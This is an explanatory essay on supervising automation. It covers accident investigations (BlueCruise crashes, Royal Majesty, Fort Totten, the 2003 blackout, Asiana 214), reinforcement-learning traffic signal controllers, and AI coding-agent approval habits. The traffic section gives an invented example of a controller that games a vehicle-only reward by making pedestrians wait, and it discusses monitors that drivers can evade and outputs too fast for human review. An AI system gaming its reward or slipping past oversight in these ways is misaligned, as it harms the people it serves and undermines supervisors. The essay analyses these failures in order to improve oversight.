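### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

The NTSB later investigated two crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial driving automation, and published its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars on a highway in Philadelphia, killing both cars' drivers. One car had apparently broken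 down, and the driver of the other had stopped to help.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (limit 70) | 72.4 mph (limit 45) |
| Ford driver's condition | No signs of intoxication | Impaired by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis |
| Likely distraction | Navigation screen | Phone |
| Gaze recorded in the last five seconds | On the road for at most 0.4 s | On the road throughout |
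| Last reminder to look at the road | 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
| Braking or steering to avoid the crash | None | None |

In both cases, the board named the driver's failure to respond as the main cause and linked it to overreliance on the automation. But overreliance is an inference about why a driver wasn't watching, and the other evidence supports it more strongly in San Antonio than in Philadelphia.

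In the San Antonio crash, the driver was following directions to a charging station. During the last five seconds before impact, as the car travelled nearly 550 feet, he looked mostly at the central screen, in glances of 1 to 1.6 seconds. This record is more informative than the 1999 simulator test in which half the drivers failed to take over, because it shows where the driver was looking. It is still imperfect. A single image from two seconds before impact appears to show one of his eyes closed and the other partly open, although the investigators found no evidence of fatigue.

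An attentive driver could probably have avoided the Honda. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Another driver had just avoided the same car with a quick lane change. But it is harder to tell at night that a vehicle ahead has stopped, and a driver on a nearly empty highway has little reason to expect a stopped car.

Since the driver was apparently sober, his behaviour is fairly good evidence that he relied on the system, because few people would look at the road less than a tenth of the time while steering at 75 miles an hour. But people also look at navigation screens in manual driving, and the investigators couldn't observe how this driver behaved without BlueCruise. He had driven the car almost 12,000 miles since buying it new, so he was familiar with it. His monitoring may have declined gradually over that time, but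 nobody had recorded how closely he watched the road in his first weeks.

A hospital test about three and a half hours after the Philadelphia crash found 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre in the driver's serum. She was also travelling 27 miles an hour above the limit in a work zone and was probably using her phone. She might well have crashed without any automation. The board described her use of BlueCruise as both misuse and overreliance, and could not establish how much experience she had with the car. The crash is therefore very weak evidence that supervision declines with familiarity. Newsday reported in March 2026 that her case, on a charge of homicide while driving under the influence, was still pending.

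### The limits of the driver-monitoring camera

BlueCruise uses a camera on the steering column to track the driver's head and eyes. In both crashes, the system recorded the driver as attentive during the last five seconds, for different reasons.

In San Antonio, the problem was how the system measured distraction. It issued a reminder only after the driver had looked away continuously for five seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five, or 96 per cent of the time, without triggering a reminder. The San Antonio driver received reminders 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, so he had twice looked away for at least five seconds. After the second, he looked at the road often enough to prevent another reminder, but not for long enough to respond to the Honda. There is no evidence that he was deliberately exploiting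 the timing, as some of the Tesla drivers seem to have learned to do.

In the Philadelphia crash, the camera recorded the direction of the driver's gaze but not what she was looking at. An image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel, roughly in line with the road. The investigators found that the system could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. It was also not designed to detect drunkenness or drowsiness. The board recommended changes to the camera system to address the repeated glances and the phone, and separately called for cars that can detect an impaired driver.

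Neither camera problem explains why the car itself failed to brake. Ford designed its cruise control so that, above 65 miles an hour, it would not slow for a vehicle that its sensors had never registered as moving. This was meant to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. Ford told the investigators that it would not expect the separate automatic emergency braking system to react to a stationary car under such conditions either.

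The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a system for avoiding crashes, but did not mention the 65-mile-an-hour threshold. Without that information, it is hard for a driver to know how much to trust the system, because smooth slowing behind moving traffic is little evidence of how the car will respond at 75 miles an hour to a stopped vehicle.

Ford pointed out that the board had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, CNN). The board's criticism is compatible with that finding because it concerned the design. In the Philadelphia crash, the board listed Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise as a contributing factor, because it let the driver go far above the speed limit in a work zone.

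Nobody can yet estimate reliably how often inattention with these systems leads to a crash. American rules require carmakers to report serious crashes involving partial automation, but only once they know about them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. Ford had filed 35 such reports by the end of 2025, three of them about fatal crashes. The NTSB thinks the national data are probably incomplete.

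## What do accident investigations show about unwatched automation?

Accident investigators study real systems, and they can often establish to the second what a machine did and what its supervisors could have seen. In each of four accidents, at sea, on a railway, on a power grid and in the air, automation had stopped doing part of its job while someone was responsible for watching it. The investigations provide good evidence about whether the supervisors could see the fault, some evidence about whether they checked less than procedure required, and almost none about whether their checking had declined over time.

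### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. An autopilot steered it along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. About an hour into the voyage, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The autopilot stopped correcting for wind and current, and the ship drifted west of its track.

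| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June, about 12:30 | The navigator compares GPS with Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, and finds that they agree within about a mile |
| 12:52 to 13:12 | The GPS signal fails, returns briefly and fails for good |
| 10 June, about 18:45 | The chief officer sees a radar target where he expects the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes, but glare stops him confirming it by eye |
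| About 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light and then several high red lights, and the second officer takes no action |
| About 21:45 | The second officer tells the master that he has seen the next buoy, although he has not |
| Soon after 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead, and again the second officer takes no action |
| 22:25 | The ship runs aground near Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles from where the officers think it is |

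The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes a fault that the officers could have seen but could easily miss. When the GPS receiver lost the signal, it chirped for one second and then showed the small letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen three inches high, in the chart room behind the console where the officers worked. The receiver had a connection for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not used it. The map on the main console looked the same as before. Nobody was hurt in the grounding, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

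The autopilot had its own loud alarm, which sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's dead-reckoned estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was dead reckoning too, both calculations used the same compass and speed log, so they agreed however far the ship drifted. The officers had some reason to rely on this alarm, because earlier interruptions to the GPS signal had usually set it off. The NTSB called this "primary/backup inversion", Wiener and Curry's term for when people start to use a backup alarm as their main source of information.

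It is harder to say whether the officers checked less than procedure required. The company told them to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, and the master wanted a position plotted on the chart every hour. They made the hourly plots, but they took the positions from the GPS receiver, so each plot repeated its error. The master visited the bridge often, but he looked at the same chart and electronic map. The company's rule did not specify how to check a position or require a comparison with Loran-C. The board held that the officers should have compared the GPS and Loran-C positions anyway, as a matter of basic seamanship.

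Comparing the two positioning systems would probably have revealed the error. It reached 17 miles in 33 hours, or about half a mile an hour if it grew steadily, so within about two hours it would have exceeded the mile or so that officers considered normal near Bermuda. The chief officer testified that he compared the systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart, when the difference should have been about 14 miles. He may have misread an instrument or misremembered, and the company did not require a written record that could settle the question. The board concluded that nobody deliberately cross-checked the systems.

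Other lapses are clearer. Someone had left the depth alarm at zero, the setting for use in port, instead of the usual three metres at sea. Set correctly, the alarm might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The ship's procedures also told officers to call the master if they failed to sight a navigation mark on time. Instead, the second officer reported a buoy he had not seen, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

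The board suggested that the officers may have stopped using two independent sources because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years, although the ship had been in service for only three. Nobody had recorded how often officers cross-checked positions in 1992, so a decline can't be confirmed. The explanation also fits the chief officer better than the second officer. The chief officer had stood watches on the ship for 30 of the previous 36 months, which is long enough for habits to slip. The second officer had joined less than six weeks before the accident, and said that it was not his practice to verify the GPS with Loran-C. His own checking had little time to decline, though he may have copied colleagues who had once been more careful.

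### The Washington Metro collision

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train under automatic control ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train.

Metro located its trains with track circuits, which send an electrical signal along the rails of each section of track. If the signal reaches the far end, the system treats the section as empty. A train's wheels divert the signal, so a weak or missing signal means that a train is there. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the collision to interference inside the control equipment, which produced a false signal that resembled the real one and made a section appear empty while a train was standing in it.

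Five days earlier, workers had finished replacing a part of this circuit. Its transmitter power also rose from 30 to 55 per cent. In later tests, the interference could hide a train at 55 per cent but not at 30 or 60 per cent, so a small change in power could make the circuit unsafe.

Train 214 stopped because the system no longer sent it a permitted speed. Its operator assumed he was waiting for the train ahead of his, which was normal. For train 112, behind him, the permitted speed dropped to zero at 4:56:41 and returned to 55 miles an hour at 4:57:20. The collision cut the electric power 48 seconds later. The display in train 112 showed its operator that she could proceed. Investigators found her emergency brake button pressed, so she had probably seen the stopped train, but too late.

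In principle, the controllers in Metro's operations centre had a better chance of noticing the fault. Their software raised an alarm when a track circuit's reports did not fit the movement of trains. Each week it produced about 5,000 alarms for circuits that reported a train where there seemed to be none, and about 3,000 for circuits that reported empty track where there seemed to be a train, as happened at Fort Totten. Because there were so many, Metro classed both types as minor, and the computer deleted any alarm that nobody had acknowledged within 60 seconds. If a whole train vanished from the display for 30 seconds, the software removed it without an alarm. This feature removed more than 1,000 "ghost" trains a week.

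This is alarm overload, in which alarms arrive faster than people can investigate them. If each of the 8,000 weekly alarms took ten minutes to investigate, the work would take about 1,330 hours. With two controllers at each of three consoles around the clock, the centre had only 1,008 controller-hours a week for all its work. If one of the 3,000 weekly alarms about empty track had concealed a real train, a controller who dismissed all of them would have been right 99.97 per cent of the time. Repairing track circuits would have helped much more than greater diligence from controllers, because about 100 of the 3,000 circuits caused most of the alarms.

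Metro's procedure let the computer delete the alarms, so it is hard to accuse the controllers of checking less than procedure required. The clearer breach was in maintenance. After two near-collisions close to Rosslyn station in 2005, Metro developed a better test for track circuits and issued bulletins requiring it. None of the technicians investigators interviewed knew about the test, which the NTSB concluded would have identified the faulty circuit before the accident. The test had never become part of the technicians' work, so they had not grown lax about a check they used to make.

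Evidence of decline is weak here too. Records from the Rosslyn circuit showed the same fault as far back as 1988, the earliest year with data. The board blamed Metro's lack of a safety culture and the low priority its managers gave to faults in the train control system. Controllers may have taken the alarms more seriously when the system was new, but the alarm counts cover only the period around the accident.

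### Automatic operation returns to Washington

After the collision, Metro's operators drove the trains manually for 15 years. The trains still received their permitted speeds through the track circuits, so manual driving gave operators more to do but still depended on the equipment that had failed. *Metro to begin transition to self-driving trains in December* (2024), from the Washington news station WTOP, reports that Metro said it had dealt with all the safety concerns from 2009, including the track circuits.

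Metro also needed the agreement of the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, an independent regulator, which mainly required a safety certification showing that Metro had completed the steps needed for automatic operation. On 9 December 2024, the commission agreed to automatic operation and higher speeds on the Red Line only. Its review of the certification for the other lines would continue, according to its *WMSC Meeting Minutes* (2025). Operators stayed in the cab. Mass Transit's *WMATA to begin first phase of automatic train operation* reports that they remained responsible for passengers' safety and would monitor the track, the train and the doors.

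Automatic service began on 15 December. Trains' *Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns* (2024) noted that some trains slightly overran their stopping points on the first day. The problem grew, and Metro introduced measures against it on 31 December. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *ATO Training Inspection* (2025) treats both overruns and short stops as safety risks. A train that stops in the wrong place may have some doors beyond the platform.

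The commission itself checked whether the December measures were in place. For the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *ATO Operation, Train Operations, and Station Berthing* (2025), an inspector made an unannounced visit to Union Station in January and spent an hour watching where trains stopped. Because of the overruns, the commission refused in April to let Metro extend automatic operation. It allowed the extension in May, according to WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025).

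The early results on those two lines were good, but the Red Line's problem persisted. WTOP's *Metro’s early tests of automated trains are positive* (June 2025) quotes a finding that the system "cannot be relied upon to make station stops at fixed locations". Operators caused some trains to run past the platform by pressing a button that cancels the automatic station stop. Officials said they would resolve the safety concerns before extending automatic operation to more lines.

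Unlike the Fort Totten fault, an overrun is visible to the operator and everyone on the platform. In 2009, the operator of the struck train was driving by hand because he didn't like where the automatic system stopped at platforms, although Metro expected him to use automatic control. Frequent overruns may well keep today's operators suspicious of station stops. But they won't necessarily make them more watchful for an undetected train between stations, since people in the pasteurisation experiments who saw one controller fail kept trusting the others.

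### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power failure hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people, according to the official *Interim Report* (2003). It began in Ohio, in the network of the utility FirstEnergy. FirstEnergy's alarm software was out of action that afternoon, and so was a state estimator at the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which coordinated the region's grid. A state estimator calculates the condition of the whole grid from scattered measurements, so that engineers can test whether it would survive the loss of another line.

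The times below come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report* (2004) and *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) by the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry's reliability body.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:15 | MISO's estimator gives faulty results, and an analyst switches off its automatic runs to find the problem |
| About 13:00 | The analyst fixes the problem but forgets to switch the automatic runs back on |
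| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's operators receive their last alarm |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility phones FirstEnergy about a line that briefly disconnected, for which FirstEnergy has no alarm |
| About 14:40 | MISO staff discover that the estimator is not running automatically |
| 15:05 to 15:41 | Three major FirstEnergy lines touch trees and disconnect, one after another |
| About 15:45 | FirstEnergy's operators begin to suspect the alarm software |
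| 16:04 | MISO's estimator is fully working again |
| 16:06 | The cascade of failures begins |

The alarm software failed without raising an alarm, but the operators could still have noticed that routine alarms had stopped. Suppose, for illustration, that these alarms arrive at random, once every three minutes on average. The chance of 15 minutes without one is then *e*^(−5), or less than 1 per cent. By that reckoning, the silence was suspicious before 14:30, more than half an hour before the first of the three lines failed. But a panel with no new alarms usually means that all is well, and people are not good at noticing when something fails to happen.

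NERC described FirstEnergy's operators as "complicit" because they did not recognise the failure for more than 90 minutes. It is less clear which procedure they broke. No specific rule even required FirstEnergy to warn MISO when it lost a critical monitoring function. With such a warning, MISO and the neighbouring utilities could have watched FirstEnergy's network more closely.

The idle estimator was a different kind of lapse. The analyst had switched off its automatic runs because it was giving bad results, so too much trust in a reliable machine hardly explains why it was off. He then forgot to turn the automatic runs back on, which is easy to do when a repair has gone well. Neither failure involved a documented decline in checking over months or years. The Task Force told the two countries' leaders that the blackout could have been prevented, but that conclusion covers the whole chain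 of events, including the trees.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The pilot flying was a captain new to the 777, with an instructor beside him. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) explains why the aircraft was flying too slowly. During the approach, the pilot selected an unsuitable autopilot mode, disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle normally controls the engines to hold a chosen speed, but these actions put it into a mode in which it stopped controlling speed.

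According to AINonline's *Asiana 214*, the aircraft dropped below the correct path and its target speed about a mile and a half, or a little over half a minute, from the runway. A low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact. The instructor pushed the throttles forward 7 seconds before impact and only then called for the crew to abandon the landing. The engines could not produce enough thrust in time.

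The speed was displayed in front of both pilots. Flight Safety Foundation adds that the thrust levers were at idle and the aircraft was descending faster than it should have been. The change in the autothrottle's behaviour was much less obvious. The pilots therefore had good information about the fault's effect but poor information about its cause, whereas the Royal Majesty's main console had shown neither.

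Asiana 214 is the clearest of the four cases of people checking less than their job required. Pilots have to monitor airspeed during an approach whether or not the autothrottle is on, and the NTSB listed inadequate monitoring of airspeed among the probable causes. It also cited the complexity of the automatic systems, which Boeing's documentation described inadequately. The board's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said the crew had relied too much on automated systems without fully understanding how the systems interacted, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014).

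That statement contains two explanations. Years of flying with dependable autothrottles may have taught the crew not to worry about speed. Or the pilot may have misunderstood what this autothrottle would do in this mode, like the drivers in Ford's tests who thought the car would steer itself back into its lane. The second explanation does not require supervision to have declined, and it fits a pilot who was still learning the aircraft. The board also attributed the poor monitoring to fatigue and workload. Whether the pilot had lost some of his skill at flying by hand is a separate question.

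### Is complacency a "folk model"?

*Human Factors and Folk Models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004) argues that complacency explains very little. The paper calls it a folk model, a popular idea that sounds like an explanation but lacks scientific content. Folk models, it says, substitute one label for another instead of breaking a phenomenon into measurable parts. They are also too vague for evidence to disprove, and people apply them too easily to new situations.

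Investigators risk circular reasoning if they say the officer missed the fault because he was complacent, when their evidence of complacency is that he missed it. Hindsight makes this worse. An investigator knows which one of a hundred signs mattered, so a supervisor who was attending to the other 99 can look negligent. This argument goes further than Moray and Inagaki's objection, which still left room for real complacency.

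Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. They mainly defended the three concepts in their title, and treated complacency as something that can follow from too much trust. They argued that researchers can measure these concepts separately from the outcome and make falsifiable predictions about them. The concepts also lead to different remedies. Metzger and Parasuraman's eye-movement recordings of air traffic controllers are the kind of evidence needed to support this argument.

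The Royal Majesty case partly supports the reply. The second officer testified that he never used Loran-C to verify the GPS. He would have had this habit even if the cable had held and the ship had reached Boston safely. He also said that he had reported the buoy because the GPS showed the ship on track. His reasoning is evidence of automation bias, independent of the grounding. But calling him complacent still requires a standard, and the board took the rule about two independent sources from good seamanship because the company had not written it down.

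Hindsight can make warnings in the same case look clearer than they were at the time. The second officer could reasonably have taken the yellow light that a lookout reported at about 20:30 as a sign that he was on course, because the buoys in the Boston traffic lanes also had yellow lights. The high red lights were a clearer warning, because ships in the lanes could not normally see them. An investigator who lists both sightings as equally obvious clues has let knowledge of the outcome influence the judgement.

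Dekker and Hollnagel have the better argument about Fort Totten. Calling the controllers complacent would only restate that they did not act on the alarms. The number of alarms explains why they did not, and it suggests a remedy, repairing about 100 circuits, that someone who only urged vigilance would miss. NERC's word "complicit" has a similar weakness because it assigns blame for not noticing a silence without explaining why the silence was hard to notice.

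Asiana 214 illustrates why the 2008 reply is right that different problems need different remedies. If the crew trusted the autothrottle too much, training should teach pilots to check their speed more often. If the crew misunderstood it, Boeing and the airline should explain it better or change the design. Using a single word for both problems would hide this difference. But the investigation could not cleanly separate the two, because nobody had measured what the pilots believed or where they were looking before the crash.

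The objection is generally stronger against the use of the word in accident reports than against the experiments. An experimenter can set the standard beforehand and count the checks whether or not anything goes wrong, while an investigator usually already knows the outcome. The NTSB did look beyond the label in the Royal Majesty case. It put the officers' overreliance first in its statement of probable cause, but also blamed their training, the design of the bridge equipment and the company's procedures.

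### Why accidents cannot give a rate

Investigators seldom study voyages that end safely, so their cases can't show how often supervisors fail to monitor automation or how much this raises the risk of an accident.

Suppose officers skip the cross-check on 800 of 1,000 voyages, and one voyage in 200 ends in an accident whether or not they make the check. There would be four accidents without a cross-check and one with it. An investigator would find a missing cross-check in 80 per cent of the accidents, even though skipping it had no effect on the accident rate. To detect a real effect, the investigator would also need to know how often officers skip the check on uneventful voyages.

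Metro's tests after the collision show how much selection can distort an estimate of how common a fault is. Engineers first tested 96 track circuits, concentrating on those with suspicious records and others in the same equipment rooms. Twenty of them, or 21 per cent, had interference of the kind found at Fort Totten. Metro then tested 1,482 circuits across the system and found it in 82, or less than 6 per cent. Only eight of the 82 had interference strong enough to need correction. The first batch alone would have suggested that the problem was almost four times as common as the second batch did.

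The four accidents here are an even more selective sample. They are well known partly because automation failed and people noticed late, so we should expect all four to have this in common. The same applies to the fatal crashes with partial driving automation. A detailed investigation can establish how one failure led to harm and whether closer watching would have prevented it. The answer differs between cases. A glance at the Loran-C receiver at almost any time on the second day could have saved the Royal Majesty from grounding. At Fort Totten, a controller who spotted the fault when train 112 began to accelerate would have had 48 seconds to understand it and stop the train by radio.

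Metro's overrun reports are more useful for estimating a rate, because the agency also knows how many station stops its trains make. But they measure how often the automation fails, and provide little evidence of how closely operators watch it when it is working.

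## Does supervision become harder when the controller learns or is updated?

The track circuit at Fort Totten failed to detect a train five days after workers finished replacing one of its parts. Metro's controllers could have learned little about the altered circuit from years of records on the old equipment. Adaptive controllers also change, through training or software updates, and a supervisor's experience of them can go out of date. This makes supervision harder, but how much harder depends on what has changed.

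### Changes to settings, policies and software

The mildest kind of change affects only the controller's settings. The controller in the earlier junction example adjusts its green times by a fixed rule, dividing green time in proportion to measured demand. An operator who has watched it for a year knows how it responds to a busy main road, and that knowledge remains useful as long as the detectors and road layout stay the same. The agency mainly has to retest the rule's inputs, such as the detector counts, or the saturation flow after roadworks remove a lane.

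Other controllers use a learned policy, which is a rule that links each set of measurements to an action. A training program uses data to set the numbers in the rule, often thousands of them in a neural network. If training ends before the controller goes into service, operators can still rely on their experience for traffic like the traffic they have seen, but much less for anything unfamiliar. An operator can work out on paper what the proportional rule would do if side-road traffic doubled, but someone has to test a learned policy to find out, preferably in a simulation. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) identifies unexpected demand outside the training set as a key obstacle to practical use. If training continues in service, the controller may treat even familiar traffic differently from one month to the next, so the agency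 has to keep repeating its tests.

A new software version can change the rule, the policy, the processing of camera images or the alarms. The operator's knowledge of the road and its drivers still applies after an update, but their knowledge of the controller applies only to the parts that did not change, and they may have to rely on the supplier to tell them which parts those are. The agency can run recorded traffic through both versions and compare the timings. It should also repeat its fault tests, including those for an undercounting detector and a switch to the fallback, because an update that improves ordinary performance might still impair how the system handles faults.

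Frequent updates also limit what can be inferred from a clean record. If a supplier installs a new version every three months and the agency treats each one as a new controller, a single junction never accumulates more than about 2,190 hours with one version. Even if no failures occur in that time, the 3/*n* bound still allows for a rate of about one a month. Most updates are probably small enough for some of the older record to count, but nobody can say how much without knowing what changed.

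### How a reinforcement-learning signal controller works

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller observes the current conditions (the state), does something (the action) and receives a number that scores the result (the reward). At a junction, the state might be the number of vehicles waiting in each lane and which lights are green. The action is choosing which approaches get a green light next. The reward might be minus the number of vehicles waiting, so shorter queues score higher.

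Choosing whatever scores best in the next few seconds would be short-sighted, because clearing a small queue now may let a larger one build up elsewhere. A common method, the deep Q-network, therefore trains a neural network to estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward that should follow from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, training moves this estimate towards

*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

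where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. The discount factor *γ*, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. During training, the controller usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another to find out what happens. Trying things out on real drivers would be slow and possibly dangerous, so developers usually train the controller in a traffic simulation.

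Constraints limit what the controller may do, whatever reward it expects. It might have to keep each green light on for a minimum time, for example, or follow a fixed order of phases.

### What the reward leaves out

Training improves a controller only on what its reward measures, and many rewards cover only vehicles. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) reviews earlier designs and reports that studies of vehicles alone typically base the reward on delay, queue length, waiting time, throughput or speed. A few designs add pedestrian waiting time.

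An invented example shows how such a controller can score well while making pedestrians wait. A signalled crossing stops a road for 20 seconds each time it shows a walk signal. The road carries 900 vehicles an hour, which arrive evenly, and its saturation flow is 1,800 vehicles an hour. Each stop therefore causes a total of 100 seconds of vehicle waiting time. Pedestrians arrive at random, 120 an hour, and wait for the next walk signal to start, which takes on average half the time between signals. The controller's reward is minus the total vehicle waiting time.

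| Waiting per hour | Walk signal every 60 s | Walk signal every 180 s |
|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | 6,000 s | 2,000 s |
| All pedestrians | 3,600 s | 10,800 s |
| Everyone | 9,600 s | 12,800 s |

Suppose a traffic controller rewarded for reducing vehicle waiting learns to show the walk signal only every three minutes. Vehicle waiting falls by two-thirds, but the average pedestrian waits 90 seconds instead of 30, and total waiting rises by a third. Some pedestrians would presumably give up and cross on red. A performance report based on vehicle detectors would show the same improvement as the reward, so the supervisor should also check the time between a press of the pedestrian button and the walk signal.

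With fewer than about 67 pedestrians an hour, the longer interval would reduce total waiting time even if the reward counted everyone equally. Someone also has to decide, before training starts, whether a second of a pedestrian's time in the rain should count the same as a second of a driver's.

Simulations suggest that including pedestrians in a traffic controller's reward can reduce their waiting, but that the form of the reward also matters. In *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a controller that served both pedestrians and vehicles cut waiting by up to 67 per cent for pedestrians and up to 39 per cent for vehicles. *DeCoR* (2026) started from a reward based on the longest wait multiplied by the length of the queues, calculated for both groups, but vehicles benefited more. Linearly increasing penalties reduced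 total vehicle waiting by 50.3 per cent and pedestrian waiting by 5.9 per cent, while exponentially increasing penalties reduced them by 54.6 and 15.1 per cent.

A wrong goal may also be difficult to correct after training. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained controllers on one reward and judged them on another that gave more weight to efficiency, emissions, safety or fairness. On every road network, these controllers did worse than those trained directly on the second reward. Of three remedies, only the one that first estimated the missing weights improved performance. The other two made it worse. The study simulated only vehicles, so it did not test the effect on pedestrians.

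### Safety limits outside the learned policy

Developers can keep the most dangerous decisions away from the learned policy by passing its requests through separate, simpler software. In the simulations in *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Optimization for Emergency-Priority Traffic Signal Control* (2026), every controller requests a phase, and a shared "safety supervisor" allows the lights to change only after the current green has lasted at least four time steps. The supervisor also inserts an all-red step.

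Someone still has to choose limits that suit the people who use the junction. *Virtual Traffic Police* (2026) simulates a junction where green lights last between 15 and 45 seconds. When elderly people are crossing, it raises the minimum to 30 seconds, based on a walking speed of 1.3 metres a second. A pedestrian at that speed covers 39 metres in 30 seconds but less than 20 in 15, so a controller that kept to the 15-second minimum could leave someone in the middle of a wide road.

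With these limits, some of what an operator has learned still holds after an update. If the limit software stays the same, a newly trained policy can't shorten a green below the minimum, whatever it requests. The agency needs to test that software thoroughly and retest it when it changes. But the limits do little to prevent poor decisions that stay within them. In the crossing example, a minimum green would not shorten the three-minute wait, whereas a maximum pedestrian wait would.

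Limits also affect performance, so developers should include them in training. Al Rafi and colleagues imposed American phase rules on policies trained without them, and some versions of the rules prohibited about 43 per cent of possible phase changes. When a policy requested a forbidden change, the simulated signal kept its current phase. Performance fell, though less than under most other kinds of mismatch. It recovered better when the software instead used the policy's highest-ranked permitted action.

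### Results in simulation and on the street

In simulation, reinforcement learning usually outperforms ordinary signal control. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports 46.3 per cent less delay than a fixed-time signal and 34.4 per cent less than a vehicle-actuated one, at medium demand. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) used a more realistic phase structure and a stronger baseline, an optimised vehicle-actuated signal, and found 11 to 32 per cent less delay, depending on the traffic movement, at one simulated junction. It also lists work still needed before such controllers can be used on real streets, including better tests under varying demand.

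There is much less evidence from real streets. A team in Lemgo, Germany, said it was the first in the world to test deep reinforcement learning on traffic lights under real conditions, according to Fraunhofer's *Traffic lights controlled using artificial intelligence*. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* reports that the project covered one junction and ended in August 2022 after about 30 months. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Project KISLEK* reports that travel time fell by around 10 per cent. The same page describes a follow-up for several linked junctions in Bremerhaven, which ran from June 2024 to December 2025. The follow-up returned to simulation despite the successful trial at one junction, and its design includes a separate safety controller.

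Al Rafi and colleagues studied why performance drops when a policy is used outside the simulator it learned in. They moved policies from one simulator to a second, modified one that stood in for the real world, and introduced mismatches one at a time. Every kind of mismatch lowered performance, and delays of 20 to 60 seconds between a decision and its effect lowered it most. Controllers that predicted the traffic at the end of the delay recovered most of that loss.

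Failed detectors did less damage, but even the best available remedy for them often made the controller worse. This is a problem for agencies because a supplier might reasonably sell an update as more robust to broken detectors. A remedy that worked on one road network could fail on another, so an agency would still need to test it locally. However, each value in these detailed comparisons came from a single run, so some of the differences between networks may be due to chance.

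### Two hundred plans in 50 seconds

Beijing Daily reports that the system at 19 junctions in Haidian can generate about 200 signal timing plans within 50 seconds. A large AI model first analyses traffic volumes, queue lengths and congestion. The newspaper does not say whether the plans are alternatives for one junction or cover several, or whether the system uses reinforcement learning.

At 30 seconds per plan, a person would need 100 minutes to review 200 plans. By then the traffic would have changed, and most of the plans would be useless. Reviewing only the plans that the system puts into effect would still take too long. If each of the 19 junctions received a new plan every 50 seconds, there would be 1,368 plans an hour, which would take more than 11 hours to review. Twelve people could barely keep up if they worked without breaks and 30 seconds were enough to spot a bad plan.

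The supervisor therefore has to review the controller's limits in advance and its results afterwards. In Haidian, an engineer could decide once whether the 15-second limit on extending a green is acceptable, then check each day that queues and waiting times are acceptable too. This takes far less time than reviewing every plan, and it may catch more problems, since a plan that looks sensible can still work badly on the road.

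Decisions that each stay within a limit can still have a large total effect. If the signals repeat every 90 seconds, extending one approach's green by 15 seconds in every cycle takes ten minutes of green an hour from the others. Every decision would be within the limit while the side street's queue kept growing. Outcome reviews have to cover everyone who might lose green time, over a period long enough for small changes to add up.

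### Approvals and interruptions with AI agents

Software developers have recently gone through a similar change, and their tools record it. Anthropic's Claude Code is an AI agent for coding, meaning an AI system that can take actions such as running code or editing files. By default, it asks the user to approve each action. Users can also let it act without asking (auto-approve) and interrupt it when they want to.

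Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed usage logs from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent among those with around 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and intervening when necessary.

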